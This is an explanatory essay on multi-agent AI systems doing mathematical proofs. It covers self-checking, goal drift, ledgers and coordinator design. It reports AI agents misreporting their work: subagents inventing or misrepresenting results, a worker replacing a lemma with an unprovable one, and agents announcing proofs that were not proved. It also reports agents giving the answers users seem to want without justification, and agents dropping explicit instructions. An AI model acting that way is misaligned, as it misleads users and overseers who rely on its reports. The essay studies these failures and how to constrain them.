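*Hard2Verify* (2025) gives a more favourable picture of self-checking. Three models checked their own solutions to hard problems step by step, and their verdicts were compared with those of human experts. Each model judged a consistently higher share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. If 80 of 100 steps are correct, a checker that approves everything agrees with the experts on 80. To agree on 85, it has to catch five more errors than the number of correct steps it wrongly rejects. The models therefore catch some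 of their own errors, and *Vibe Reasoning* goes too far in saying that they cannot reliably evaluate their own outputs on any task of this kind. But one missed error can ruin a proof, so a checker has to be much more accurate than this before people can rely on its approval.

A different model may catch errors that the first one overlooks. Schwartz had GPT and Gemini check Claude's calculations, and they caught errors that Claude had missed, though in a few places all three missed the same terms.

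### Prompts that demand a solution

A prompt can also push an agent toward a result without containing anything false. Schwartz noticed that when he forced Claude to think hard about a question, it eventually gave the answer he seemed to want, even without justification. He added a rule to its standing instructions requiring it to either show a calculation or say "I don't know". He found that such instructions helped a little, but not enough.

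The evidence that a prompt's wording matters is better for cases where the premise is false. When Petrov and colleagues told models to check whether a problem was correct before trying to solve it, DeepSeek-V3.1's rate of false proofs fell by 34.4 percentage points, or about half, and other models improved by less. None of these studies isolates the pressure that Schwartz describes, where the statement may well be true but the agent has not proved it.

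*Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) describes a related technique that Google DeepMind's researchers use, called "balanced prompting". They ask the model for a proof or a refutation in the same prompt, so that the wording favours neither. For n² + n + 41, the worker would have had reason to look for a counterexample from the start. But the prompt still calls for a definite answer, and an agent on an open problem will often have neither a proof nor a refutation.

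### Letting an agent report that it has failed

The direct remedy is to accept "not solved" as a proper result. Asking for a confidence score works less well. Petrov and colleagues sampled 16 responses from each Qwen model and chose among them by reported confidence. The best variant reduced false proofs by 6.4 points, and the others had little effect or made things worse.

Aletheia, the DeepMind agent from the previous section, is designed to be able to report failure. A generator proposes a solution and a verifier looks for flaws. A reviser repairs minor flaws, but the generator starts again if the flaws are critical. The Decoder reports that this loop ends when the verifier accepts a solution or the agent reaches a limit on attempts. Luong and Mirrokni say that the ability to report failure made researchers using the agent more efficient.

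The team ran two versions of Aletheia, each on a different Gemini base model, for First Proof's February round. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* reports that both versions submitted answers to the same six problems. On the other four, they either reported finding no solution or returned nothing in time. Before submission, Gemini 3 Deep Think used a separate prompt to label each candidate as correct, fixable or wrong, and this filter removed one draft.

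Experts accepted nine of the twelve answers, one of them by five votes to two. Of the other three, one relied on an outdated interpretation of a technical term, one was inadequate, and one had a critical flaw. The filter had labelled the last answer fixable, but the automatic revision did not remove the flaw.

So 75% of the answers the two versions returned were correct. If the agents had also submitted wrong proofs in the eight cases where they returned nothing, the figure would have been 9 out of 20, or 45%. People who announce AI results can overclaim too. According to InfoQ's *Google’s Aletheia Advances the State of the Art* (2026), OpenAI first reported six solutions in the same round and reduced the number to five after a flaw turned up in one.

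When an agent declines to answer, it sometimes withholds a correct proof. Suppose an agent writes proofs for 100 problems and 10 are correct (the numbers here are invented). Its verifier rejects 80% of the wrong proofs but also 20% of the correct ones, so the user receives 8 correct proofs and 18 wrong ones. An expert who needs a day to check each proof would find the 8 in 26 days, but would need 100 days to find all 10. The Aletheia team suspects that many mathematicians would accept such a trade, because expert time for checking is scarce. Someone who cares about one particular theorem might not accept it.

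It is unclear how often Aletheia rejected correct proofs, since the First Proof results don't include that rate. The limit on attempts also matters. On Problem 7, which had appeared as an open problem in a book, the successful version used about ten times as much computation as the team had seen before, partly because the verifier kept sending work back. With a tighter limit, Aletheia would have reported the problem as "not solved".

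How well the option to decline works also depends on how reliably the check behind it catches wrong answers. The earlier version of Aletheia that attempted the Erdős problems had this option too, but most of the answers that experts graded were wrong.

### When persistence is useful

A harness that penalized all optimism would lose results, because most ideas for a hard problem fail and an agent that gave up at the first sign of trouble would rarely solve one. The August run on the zeta function failed many times before it produced its new bound. Schwartz's project went through 110 drafts in two weeks and ended with a new theorem in quantum field theory. He estimates that Claude made his research about ten times faster.

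More time alone does not help, though. Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the best run on each of their five tasks another 12 hours and $10 of model use. The results did not improve, and the agents spent much of the extra time on retries. The one run that had beaten the older methods also beat the published solution that the researchers had withheld, scoring 0.589 against 0.463. Its agent kept track of its results, made targeted changes and recovered from errors without repeating work.

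Agents can give up too early, as well as overclaim, because they draw conclusions without checking. In another *ResearchGym* experiment, an agent started three training jobs, saw empty logs and cancelled all three after 52 minutes because it assumed they had failed. Like the agent with the frozen log, it did not find out what the jobs were doing.

A supervisor can let an agent be as hopeful as it likes about what to try next, but should be strict about what the agent reports as done. "This approach should work" is fine in a worker's notes, but "proved" should come with a check that could have failed. Between attempts, it helps to ask what the agent has learned since the last one. If it has only rewritten the same argument more confidently, it has learned nothing. A worker testing whether n² + n + 41 is always prime is usefully persistent when it goes on from n = 39 to n = 40, where the formula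 first gives a composite number.

*Thinking Like a Mathematician* (2026) describes an agent that revises its intermediate goals in response to counterexamples and records the reason and evidence for each change. A reader can use that record to tell whether a long run was making progress or repeating itself, which is hard to judge from the agent's own announcements.

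## How a long run loses sight of its theorem

An agent can report honestly on every step and still end a long run with a theorem nobody asked for. In the n² + n + 41 example, a worker swapped the user's question for an easier one all at once. Goal drift over several days is harder to notice because it happens through small changes, often made by different agents, and each change looks reasonable to the agent making it.

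### How a theorem changes along the way

Suppose a user asks a team to prove that n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, is never a perfect square when n > 1. The coordinator bases its plan on the lemma that for every whole number m ≥ 1, there is a prime p with m < p ≤ 2m. Let m be n/2, rounded down. Then p is at most n, so p divides n!. Since 2p is greater than n, no other number in the product is a multiple of p, so p appears exactly once in the prime factorization of n!. Every prime in the factorization of a perfect square appears an even number of times, so n! is not a perfect square.

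One worker proves the lemma while another writes out this deduction. A reviewer agent then finds that the estimates in the lemma's proof fail for small m, and the first worker repairs the proof by adding the condition m ≥ 4,000. The lemma is now correct, but the deduction, which is in a different file, still uses it for every m ≥ 1. Repairing the lemma has broken the deduction, and nothing in ordinary prose signals this.

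The gap is easy to close. In the list 2, 3, 5, 7, 13, 23, 43, 83, 163, 317, 631, 1259, 2503, 4001, each prime is less than twice the one before, so the list supplies a suitable p for every m below 4,000. But by this time the harness has replaced the start of the coordinator's context with a summary, which contains only the statement that factorials are not squares "by the prime lemma for large m". An agent that notices the mismatch therefore restates the theorem to fit the lemma. Since n/2 must be at least 4,000, the new theorem covers only n ≥ 8,000. Later workers build on this version, and the final report proves it correctly. The report omits the 7,998 values of n from 2 to 7,999, and a reader could discover this only by comparing it with the user's own wording.

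A stronger model that joins a run late may not correct earlier drift. The *Technical Report* (2025) on goal drift in language-model agents tested whether agents keep to a goal over more than 100,000 tokens when their surroundings suggest competing ones. All of them drifted more when the task required adapting over a long period and something pushed them off course. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents had to maximize the profits of a fictional hedge fund. Recent models mostly kept to that goal under pressure, but they often adopted the drift when their context came from a weaker agent that had already drifted. These results apply only loosely to proofs, where an agent seldom faces a competing goal, but an agent that inherits a restated theorem is in much the same position as one that inherits a drifted context.

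### Small risks across 200 statements

The danger grows with the number of statements. For example, if a proof has 200 linked statements, each is faithful to the intended mathematics with probability 0.99, and errors are independent, then all 200 are faithful with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13. If a check catches nine errors in ten and the agents correct everything it catches, each statement's chance of being wrong falls from 0.01 to 0.001, and the probability that all are faithful rises to 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 0.82.

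Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since an agent that misreads a definition will probably misstate every lemma that uses it. Suppose instead that the 200 statements form 20 groups of ten, and that each group is either all faithful or all wrong. Each statement still has a 0.99 chance of being faithful, but the chance that the whole proof is faithful is now 0.99²⁰, which is also about 0.82, without any check. The drawback is that each error makes ten statements wrong.

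The figure of 0.99 may be too high. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit in which only about 43% of proved formal statements were faithful to their originals.

### Dead ends and forgotten instructions

A long run can also fail without any change to the theorem. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes goal drift from getting lost in a growing mass of unproductive subproblems. In the factorial example, an agent might try to lower the bound of 4,000 with a better estimate, find that it needs a sharper result about gaps between primes, and spend two days on that. If it stopped to ask what the theorem still needs, it could finish with a list of fourteen primes. Asking this doesn't help an agent that has drifted, because its record of the theorem is wrong.

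An agent that forgets an instruction, such as a page limit or a required literature search, may still prove exactly what the user asked for. The lapse is more serious if the instruction was a safeguard, such as a rule to test small cases before relying on a lemma.

### The shadow evaluations

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how these problems developed over six days. The study used a "shadow evaluation", in which an agent gets the research question of an unpublished paper and that paper's authors grade the agent's answer. It drew on two machine-learning papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles what the model was prepared for.

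Claude Opus 4.8 had $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing power for experiments, and could start subagents and keep a research log. The agents did the engineering without human help, except for one repair to the harness, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Kirgis and colleagues name five causes: poor judgement of what counts as publishable research, uncreative responses to flaws in the research design, failure to abandon dead ends, poor awareness of time and budget, and instruction drift.

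Kirgis and colleagues use "instruction drift" to mean that the agents increasingly failed to follow explicit instructions. The agents acknowledged the rules on exploration early on but later ignored them. The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both papers exceeded the page limit, and the conference could have rejected them without review for that alone. The researchers attribute the drift to poor management of the context window, including what the agents lost when summaries replaced older text. The coordinating agent did follow its orders to double-check its subagents, and it caught all five cases the researchers found of a subagent inventing or misrepresenting results.

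The run on tables also shows something closer to goal drift. The agent was asked for a detector. It considered six approaches and rejected each within fourteen hours, mostly based on small experiments. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, although it had more than 100 hours left. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called the inference "a huge leap". The agent had to produce a paper and could not report failure, which may have pushed it towards a negative result.

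The agents went through many rounds of AI review without returning to the original question. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance. They responded to the reviews by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Each change made the paper more accurate but took it further from the original question, much as the condition n ≥ 8,000 did for the factorials.

Lost context is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A fault in the harness reset the tables run 14 times and the persona run five times, losing some context each time, yet the researchers saw no difference in the quality of the papers. They also repeated the tables question with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness that reread a file of instructions at every turn, and most of the failures recurred. These are only two questions in machine learning, and the graders had already answered them and knew that an AI had written the papers.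 The evaluations therefore show how a run can go wrong, but they don't measure how often runs go wrong in mathematics.

### Records outside the agents

A progress file is the simplest record of a project that does not depend on any agent's memory. In *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, Mishra-Sharma (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 spend a few days writing software that models the afterglow of the Big Bang. Claude kept a file of completed tasks, accuracy figures, known limitations and failed approaches, with the reason for each failure. Mishra-Sharma warns that if the file leaves out failed approaches, later sessions try them again.

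A second file held the goal and the plan, and Claude could edit it. Letting an agent edit its plan is convenient, but letting it edit the goal is risky because it can remove the text that would have revealed its drift. Mishra-Sharma's project was partly protected because its target was to agree with an existing program to within 0.1%, so a miss would be visible in the numbers. For a theorem, the target is the exact wording, so the original should stay in a file that agents can read but not change.

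Dozens of agents working in parallel also need to track which statements are settled, which are open and which proofs rely on them. A dependency graph records this, with each statement linked to the ones its proof uses. The graph must contain no cycles, or two lemmas could each count as proved because of the other.

Prove2Me, a platform for formalizing mathematics in Lean, is built around such a graph. Chen and colleagues store each statement separately from its proofs, and nobody can edit a statement once it is added. A proof that uses statements that are still open counts as a proof-sketch, and the platform marks its theorem as proved once all the statements below it in the graph have proofs. An agent that thinks a statement is false can submit a proof of its negation.

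On this platform, the worker in the factorial example could not have added m ≥ 4,000 to the existing lemma. It would have had to post a new lemma with that condition, and the deduction would still have depended on the original. The graph would have shown the original as the one open statement below the theorem until somebody supplied the list of primes.

A locked statement can still be wrong, and the error affects every proof that uses it. The person who starts a project on Prove2Me must therefore confirm its goal, definitions and main intermediate lemmas one by one. To help people who can't read Lean, an auditor agent that sees only the formal statement translates it back into ordinary mathematics, and the person compares the translation with the original.

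Agents can propose other lemmas freely, and they sometimes catch one another's mistakes. During a formalization of the Sensitivity Conjecture, a theorem about networks shaped like high-dimensional cubes, one agent built a proof sketch on a statement that another agent then disproved. The first agent posted a new version with the missing boundary condition, which completed that branch of the proof.

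### Eleven days on Fermat's Last Theorem

Prove2Me's largest test came in August 2026. Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher whose group at Columbia University built Prove2Me with collaborators, wanted to see how far Claude could get in formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and it was 129 pages long.

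In the failed first attempts, the agents lost track of the project's state and duplicated work. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia lab behind the platform, blames the lack of a shared dependency graph. According to Anthropic, these attempts still supplied about 7% of the lines in the final proof, excluding boilerplate.

The successful run began on August 7 on Prove2Me. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* gives a timeline with excerpts from Claude's reasoning. Humans wrote the one-line statement of the goal and no other Lean or mathematics, though they occasionally commented on priorities or encouraged the agents. Dozens of Claude agents wrote the intermediate statements, checked one another's statements and proved them. The agents used about six billion output tokens from an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1.

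They followed a known proof strategy. A counterexample to the theorem would produce an unusual elliptic curve called a Frey curve. Wiles's methods show that this curve must correspond to a modular form, a highly symmetric kind of function. A theorem of Kenneth Ribet then leads to a modular form of a type that does not exist, so there is no counterexample.

The agents used the graph to see what remained to be proved. They could work on the open statements at its edge, and proving one could complete several statements above it. They had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day and more than 10,000 by the sixth. On the seventh day, they rewired part of the graph, and the count of proved theorems below the goal fell even though no proof was lost. This count measures progress better than the total number of theorems proved, because it leaves out work that the goal does not use. By the end,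 the agents had proved about 30,300 theorems, and the final proof used 29,511 of them. Fewer than 3% were therefore surplus, though this figure doesn't include time spent on statements that nobody proved.

The last open statement was proved at 10 p.m. on August 17. Within seconds, the platform marked everything above it as proved, up to Fermat's Last Theorem.

The contrast with the early attempts suggests that the graph helped a great deal, but the comparison was not controlled. Peng's group built Prove2Me, and he also set up the Fermat project, so the people who credit the platform have a stake in it. Duplication also persisted. By Claude's own assessment after the run, about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files.

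### Checking that statements are true before proving them

Lean would not have accepted a proof of a false lemma, but agents could have spent days trying to find one. So before an agent worked on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written. They used informal arguments, special cases and known results, which take much less time than a formal proof.

On the second day, for instance, Claude reviewed a claim about the curve y² + y = x³ + x² − 9x − 15. It confirmed that the curve passes through (5, 9) by checking that both sides of the equation equal 90. It relied on published tables for the claim that the curve has only three rational points, counting one at infinity.

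At 10:10 a.m. on the ninth day, a check showed that a statement was false as written. By 12:54 p.m., the agents had corrected it and proved the whole branch above it.

Reviewers also approve false statements. On the eleventh day, before anyone had started on a proof, Claude reported that a lemma it had approved was false. Claude had argued in its review that a particular case worked, but another agent had computed the case and found a counterexample.

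A problem with another lemma came up that evening, about an hour and a half before the run ended. Claude had approved an argument that treated two maps as equal because they agreed after multiplication by r. But different maps can agree after multiplication by r, just as doubling 1 and doubling 7 both give 2 on a 12-hour clock. Another agent objected, and Claude rechecked its argument, found the mistake and decided to post a correction. Claude had noticed a similar slip in its own work less than three hours earlier, but that did not prevent the error from recurring.

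The agents also checked how much work a statement would take. On the fourth day, Claude looked at a lemma that another agent expected to take a few days. It found that the proof needed Ribet's theorem, which the project had estimated would take months. The Frey curve had a shortcut, but the lemma covered a much wider class of curves. A check like this can keep a team from working on a long subproblem that its theorem does not need.

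Anthropic says the checks caught "several" false statements early but does not count the ones they missed, so the log can't provide a measured figure to replace the nine-in-ten in the illustration. Claude chose most of the excerpts, and Anthropic did not independently verify the mathematics in them.

### How closely the proof follows its sources

The agents were careful about announcing the result. When a team member asked whether the theorem was now formalized, one agent replied that the accurate phrase was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". Prove2Me had compiled each proof separately, using only the statements directly below it. The team recompiled everything outside the platform the next morning and built the whole proof as one Lean project the day after. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate project at Imperial College London to formalize the theorem, reports in Xena's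 *FLT* (2026) that he compiled the code and checked it himself.

The goal of the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem stayed fixed, but many of the intermediate statements differ from those in the source papers. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) had one AI agent compare selected parts of the proof with their sources and a second agent challenge the findings. Some results cover only Frey curves. Others use different definitions. For example, the proof defines a modular elliptic curve differently from the literature, and the audit did not find a formal proof connecting the two definitions. None of the differences turned out to be a mathematical error.

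With 29,511 statements, some departures from the sources were almost inevitable. Even if each had a 0.999 chance of matching its source, the chance that all of them matched would be practically zero. The formal proof is still valid because Lean checks that each theorem follows from the exact statements it depends on, so a lemma that differs from the published version does no harm if it is true and strong enough for its purpose. Buzzard notes, for example, that the new argument works only for prime exponents from 17 upwards. An earlier formalization had already covered the smaller ones, and it plays the same role as the list of primes in the factorial example.

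The departures matter to anyone who wants to reuse the lemmas, and the project's documentation warns against citing its versions of the classical theorems as formalizations of the general results. The agents had a published proof to follow, so they knew roughly what each part was for. Agents working on an open problem have no such proof and must work out for themselves whether a restated lemma still leads to the theorem.

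## How a coordinating agent loses its role, and how its decisions are constrained

In a team of agents, the coordinator has to notice when a restated lemma no longer leads to the theorem, because each worker sees only its own part of the project. But the coordinator is usually a language model too, and it can drift from its job. It may start doing the workers' mathematics itself, or keep assigning tasks while accepting whatever the workers report.

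### Why coordinators are prone to drift

A coordinator works mostly from reports and summaries. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (Lu, Tjoa and Cirac, 2026) describes a team of agents that formalized a central theorem about matrix-product states, which physicists use to describe chains of quantum particles. Whenever the coordinator's conversation nearly filled its context window, the harness replaced the older exchanges with a summary and kept the list of running agents and open tasks. Because every session still carried so much text, coordination accounted for 43% of the $20,206 spent on the interactive agents, compared with 37% for writing proofs.

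A coordinator that reads only reports easily becomes as confident as the workers who wrote them. If a worker writes that an estimate is routine and the bound follows, the coordinator has no reason to doubt it, and without ever looking at proofs it will accept bad ones. It can open the proof and check, but this uses up its context window and draws it into the mathematics. If it reads every proof, it soon has little room left for the plan.

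A coordinating agent may start proving a lemma itself when it could do so almost as quickly as write instructions for a worker. It would then have to judge whether its own proof was good enough. The details of that lemma would also fill its context, and the next summary might drop the state of the other lemmas.

Many designers therefore forbid the coordinator from doing the work itself. In *Ax-Prover* (2025), the coordinator only assigns tasks, like the scheduler of a computer system. The coordinator in *Beyond the Library* (2026) writes no proofs either, so that people can trace every line to a subagent. Such a rule is weak if it exists only in the prompt. Lu and colleagues told their coordinator to "delegate liberally" but also gave it tools for editing files and running Lean, so it could have written the proofs itself.

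A coordinator can also forget what happened in earlier rounds. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (2026) warns that in a badly coordinated team, reviewers may read outdated drafts, researchers may answer old criticisms, and important objections may get lost between rounds. An abandoned plan is especially likely to come back once the record of its failure is gone, because it is still attractive for the same reasons.

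### Cases that developers have reported

The cases below come from people who built the systems. They describe what went wrong, but they don't count how often it happened.

In Lu and colleagues' project, the agents assumed early on that they could normalise a matrix-product state in two ways at once, though in general only one is possible at a time. The assumption made the theorem easier to prove but limited it to a much smaller class of states. Many later lemmas depended on it by the time human reviewers objected, so the agents had to reorganise much of the earlier work. Agents also wrote about 2,000 lines of Lean and a whole chapter of the project's written outline about matrices of size zero and chains with no particles, which have no physical meaning. The workers may have done these tasks well, but it was the coordinator's job to notice that nobody needed them.

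*Numina Fuse* (Asher, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem from a formalization of the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions. One agent could not prove a lemma, so it replaced the statement with a stronger one that was unprovable. A mathematician caught the change in review. Any agent in Fuse can also mark a lemma as proved in the project's outline, so after a worker finishes, the harness compiles the proof in Lean and downgrades the lemma's status if it finds errors or `sorry`.

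Fuse's coordinator may not write proofs. This was at first only a rule, but Asher and colleagues later enforced it by restricting the coordinator's tools. Their account shows which problems they worried about, but they did not measure how much this change, or most of the others, helped.

Coordinators do not always drift. In the shadow evaluations, the coordinating agent kept double-checking its subagents even as it lost track of other instructions.

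### STAR-PólyaMath: a program in charge

The process is harder to derail if a language model does not run it. *STAR-PólyaMath* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for competition problems whose coordinator is an ordinary Python program. The program is a state machine, so it is always in one of a few defined phases and moves between them by fixed rules. It does no mathematics itself, but starts three kinds of agent, reads their verdicts and applies the rules.

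An agent called the Reasoner does the mathematics. It first explores the problem, for example by trying small cases. If that doesn't solve it, the Reasoner writes a plan, typically with six to ten steps. The program checks that the steps are numbered and in order, but it can't check whether the plan is good.

A second agent, the Verifier, runs two tests on each finished step. The goal test compares what the step was supposed to establish with what the Reasoner delivered, and the logic test checks the reasoning. Suppose a step is meant to show that 2,112 is the smallest number of rectangles that will cover a grid in a certain way. If the Reasoner presents a valid arrangement of 2,112 rectangles, the step passes the logic test but fails the goal test, because it shows only that 2,112 are enough. The Verifier is not allowed to accept the step, so a small case of goal drift is caught before later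 steps build on it.

The Verifier can accept a step, challenge it, send the work back to an earlier step or propose a new plan. A challenge opens a debate of at most five rounds between the two agents. The program reads the outcome only from designated headings in the agents' output, so a passing remark about going back to step 2 has no effect. If the program can't read a verdict, it escalates the matter instead of guessing. A persuasive argument therefore can't influence the program directly, but it can still sway the Verifier, whose verdict the program follows.

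The third agent, the Meta-Strategist, supervises the other two. Its instructions are to act "like a PhD adviser, not a co-solver", and they include the line "Do not become a third reasoner." It may not write proofs, change files or run code. When either of the others proposes a new plan, or the program detects a stalemate or repeated timeouts, the Meta-Strategist gives one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | What happens next |
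|---|---|
| Continue | The current plan stays in force. |
| Trace back to step M | The program archives step M and everything after it, and a fresh Reasoner session starts again from there. |
| Approve replan | The program archives the whole plan, and the Reasoner writes a new one. |
| Abort | Work on the problem ends. |

A verdict to replan must list three to six directions that the next plan must not take. The program gives this list to every later Reasoner session and never deletes an entry. It also passes on useful results that the Verifier has accepted. The program allows at most three new plans per problem, so the agents can't keep starting over.

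### One stalled step

Wu and colleagues published the record of a problem on which the system got stuck. Draw a polygon along the lines of a square grid. Let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be the numbers of squares, inside or outside the polygon, that have exactly one, two or three sides on its boundary. The task is to find the largest k for which a₁ + a₂ > k·a₃ holds for every such polygon. If the polygon is the outline of a plus sign made of five squares, the numbers of boundary sides are as follows:

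```
. . 1 . .
. 2 3 2 .
1 3 0 3 1
. 2 3 2 .
. . 1 . .
```

The plus sign consists of the 0 and the four 3s. Here a₁, a₂ and a₃ are all 4, so the ratio (a₁ + a₂)/a₃ is 2. If m plus signs stand in a row and neighbours share an arm, then a₁ + a₂ = 3m + 5 and a₃ = 4m, so the ratio approaches 3/4 as the row grows. The Reasoner also searched all hole-free shapes of up to ten squares and found none with a ratio of 3/4 or less. It therefore planned to prove that k = 3/4.

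Step 4 of the plan was to prove that the ratio is always above 3/4, and the Reasoner ran out of time on it. The Meta-Strategist diagnosed a flaw in the method of proof and had the Reasoner restart the step without code. After a second timeout, it again concluded that computation was not the problem and called for a different kind of argument. After a third, it contradicted itself by attributing the failure to a computational approach, but kept the plan because it found too little evidence against it. It approved a new plan only after a fourth timeout.

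Wu and colleagues credit this decision to the Meta-Strategist's memory of accumulated failures, which they say allowed it to see that the bound was false and not merely hard to prove. But the Meta-Strategist's stated reason was that the Reasoner had now reported the bound to be false, which suggests that memory played a smaller role. The Meta-Strategist had kept the plan three times, although its instructions were to treat uncertainty as a reason to replan.

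Memory was clearly useful afterwards. The list of forbidden directions ruled out assuming that k = 3/4, repairing the old proof or searching only for shapes that fit the old answer. The Reasoner then found a denser pattern, built from n × n copies of a 4 × 4 block, whose ratio approaches 1/2. In the polygons of the final solution, the ratio first falls below 3/4 at n = 7, where a₁ + a₂ = 276 and a₃ = 373. These shapes are far larger than any in the original search. The new plan also included a proof that a₃ ≤ a₁ + 2a₂. Since a₁ is never zero, a₃ is less than 2(a₁ + a₂), so the ratio is always above 1/2 and k = 1/2.

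Similarly, on the Olympiad problem about covering a 2025 × 2025 grid with rectangles, one plan was to prove that at least 2,700 rectangles were necessary. Then one of its steps produced an arrangement with 2,112, the correct answer. In both cases, the supervisor gave up the plan when another agent found that the plan's target was false.

### Persistent and fresh supervisors

A simple calculation shows what a supervisor can learn by remembering failures. Suppose a claim has an 80% chance of being true and, if it is true, each attempt has a 30% chance of proving it. After one failed attempt, the chance that the claim is true is

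(0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2) ≈ 74%.

After three failures, 0.7³ replaces 0.7 and the chance is 58%. After ten, it is about 10%. A supervisor with no record of earlier attempts sees only one failure and arrives at 74% every time, so it never has a reason to change course.

But even a supervisor with a perfect memory would think the claim more likely true than false after three failures. Real attempts often repeat the same method, so they provide less information than the calculation assumes. Looking for a counterexample is usually a better use of time than attempting another proof. In *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory* (2026), a separate agent called the Scout checks whether a suspicious goal that has blocked the team is true.

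A long memory also preserves mistakes. A supervisor that has called a plan sound three times still has those three endorsements in its context. A fresh reviewer has no such history to defend, but it may repeat an objection the team has already answered. STAR-PólyaMath deals with this by giving its agents memories of different lengths. The Verifier starts afresh for each step but remembers the whole debate about that step. The Reasoner keeps its session until the work returns to an earlier step or a new plan begins. The Meta-Strategist keeps one session for the whole problem.

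The permanent list of forbidden directions is riskier. If the Meta-Strategist wrongly forbids the one approach that works, every later Reasoner session receives that ban. On competition problems the benefits seem to outweigh this risk, since the system scored lower in tests without the Meta-Strategist's memory. On a research problem that takes weeks, a wrong ban could do much more harm.

*What Mathematicians Teach Us About Balancing Openness and Rigor in AI Harnesses* describes a protocol by the computer scientist Chao Xu in which the coordinator marks a route as blocked and stops spending money on it when the route depends on an unknown lemma as hard as the original problem. The route can reopen if other work produces a new construction or new evidence. Each route's file records the obstacle that stopped it, so a later agent can judge whether the obstacle remains.

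Xu's protocol also keeps the coordinator from accepting a proof just because a worker says it is correct. A new proof is labeled "candidate", then "self-audited" once its author has checked it. No other agent may build on a proof with either label. Xu reports that the protocol solved three of ten open problems, but without a comparison it is hard to know how much the labels contributed.

### The MechMath Agent Team: a model with a ledger

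Research problems fit a fixed sequence of phases less well than competition problems do. *MechMath Agent Team* (Cao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps a language model as the coordinator and lets it choose the next action. But it stores the project's state outside the coordinator's conversation, in a dependency graph of tasks and a task ledger, so a task stays in the ledger even if a summary leaves it out.

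The graph shows which tasks need the results of others, so the coordinator can run independent tasks at the same time. It also gives the coordinator three ways to respond to a failure:

- For a local error, it gives a fresh copy of the task to a new agent, which does not inherit the reasoning that misled the last one.
- For a flaw in the plan, it goes back to the planning stage, so that workers don't keep repairing lemmas that the proof should not use.
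- For a deadlock, it opens a new branch with different constraints, so that the project does not have to wait for one stuck task.

The coordinator chooses among them based on why the task failed. An agent called the Regulator looks for the cause, which might be a gap in the proof, a false lemma or a mismatched definition. If the agents are still stuck, a human mathematician can step in.

The ledger has four fields for each task. For the proof that n! is never a perfect square when n > 1, it might look like this after the worker finds that its estimates fail for small m:

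| ID | Task | Owner | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | For every m ≥ 1, find a prime p with m < p ≤ 2m | Worker A | Blocked by 3 |
| 2 | Deduce the theorem from task 1 | Worker B | Waiting for 1 |
| 3 | Find suitable primes for every m < 4,000 | | Open |

Task 3 has no owner. Software checks the ledger for missing fields, so it would flag this entry before the team forgets the small cases. It also checks that every blocked task has a traceable cause, which keeps abandoned tasks from being listed as blocked.

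Workers cannot write to the ledger, so Worker A can't mark its own task as finished or add the condition m ≥ 4,000 to it. The coordinator can change entries, but only under fixed rules that the software enforces. A rule might allow a task to become "proved" only if a verifier's approval is on file. Cao and colleagues want to prevent agents from using vague language to invent progress. A report that a proof is "essentially complete" does not match any status in the example above, so it could not change the ledger.

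The coordinator also passes files between agents without reading them. For example, after one agent breaks a problem into lemmas and returns a file, the coordinator wakes a verifier and gives it the statement to check. Not reading the files saves space in the coordinator's context window, makes it much less likely to start doing the mathematics itself, and keeps it from being persuaded by a well-written but wrong proof.

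The drawback is that the coordinator depends completely on the agents that do read the files. Suppose Worker A proves the lemma only for m ≥ 4,000, and the verifier confirms the proof without comparing it with the task. The coordinator receives an approval, marks task 1 as proved and tells Worker B to go ahead. Every agent has followed the rules, but the ledger now contains a false entry that looks more official than the worker's own report would have. The rules control how a status changes but can't guarantee that it is true. STAR-PólyaMath's goal test covers this gap by requiring the Verifier to compare the result with the assignment.

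MechMath solved 11 problems in two months, including some long-standing open questions. Cao and colleagues present these results as case studies, which cannot show how much the ledger or the unread files contributed.

The system also has a memory that persists across sessions. It stores recurring errors as general warnings, such as not to confuse similar notation from different problems. A separate knowledge base holds facts about particular theorems. General warnings are more likely to be useful on the next problem, but a warning that is too broad can steer agents away from a method that would have worked.

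### Limits on single decisions

Some systems leave most choices to the agents and put strict conditions on the few that could do the most damage. In *Turing Agent* (2026), before an agent can split a theorem into smaller claims, it must prove in Lean that the claims together imply the theorem. This happens before anyone works on the claims, so the team doesn't spend days on lemmas that would not be enough to prove the theorem. In the factorial example, the lemma for m ≥ 4,000 would not pass by itself, because it leaves out the small values of n.

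In *Paper2Lean* (2026), the coordinator may add an assumption to a theorem only after repeated failed attempts, and only if the agent that plans the proofs has named what is missing. This stops the coordinator from weakening a theorem at the first difficulty. But repeated failure is also when it has the most reason to weaken the theorem, and agents still decide whether the assumption was really missing from the paper or just makes the proof easier.

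In *Colombo* (2026), two levels of supervisor divide these decisions. A local coordinator can abandon one method and try another, but only a higher-level agent called the Brain can change the assignment. So a local coordinator that has spent hours on a hard problem can't replace it with an easier one.

### Decisions that need judgement

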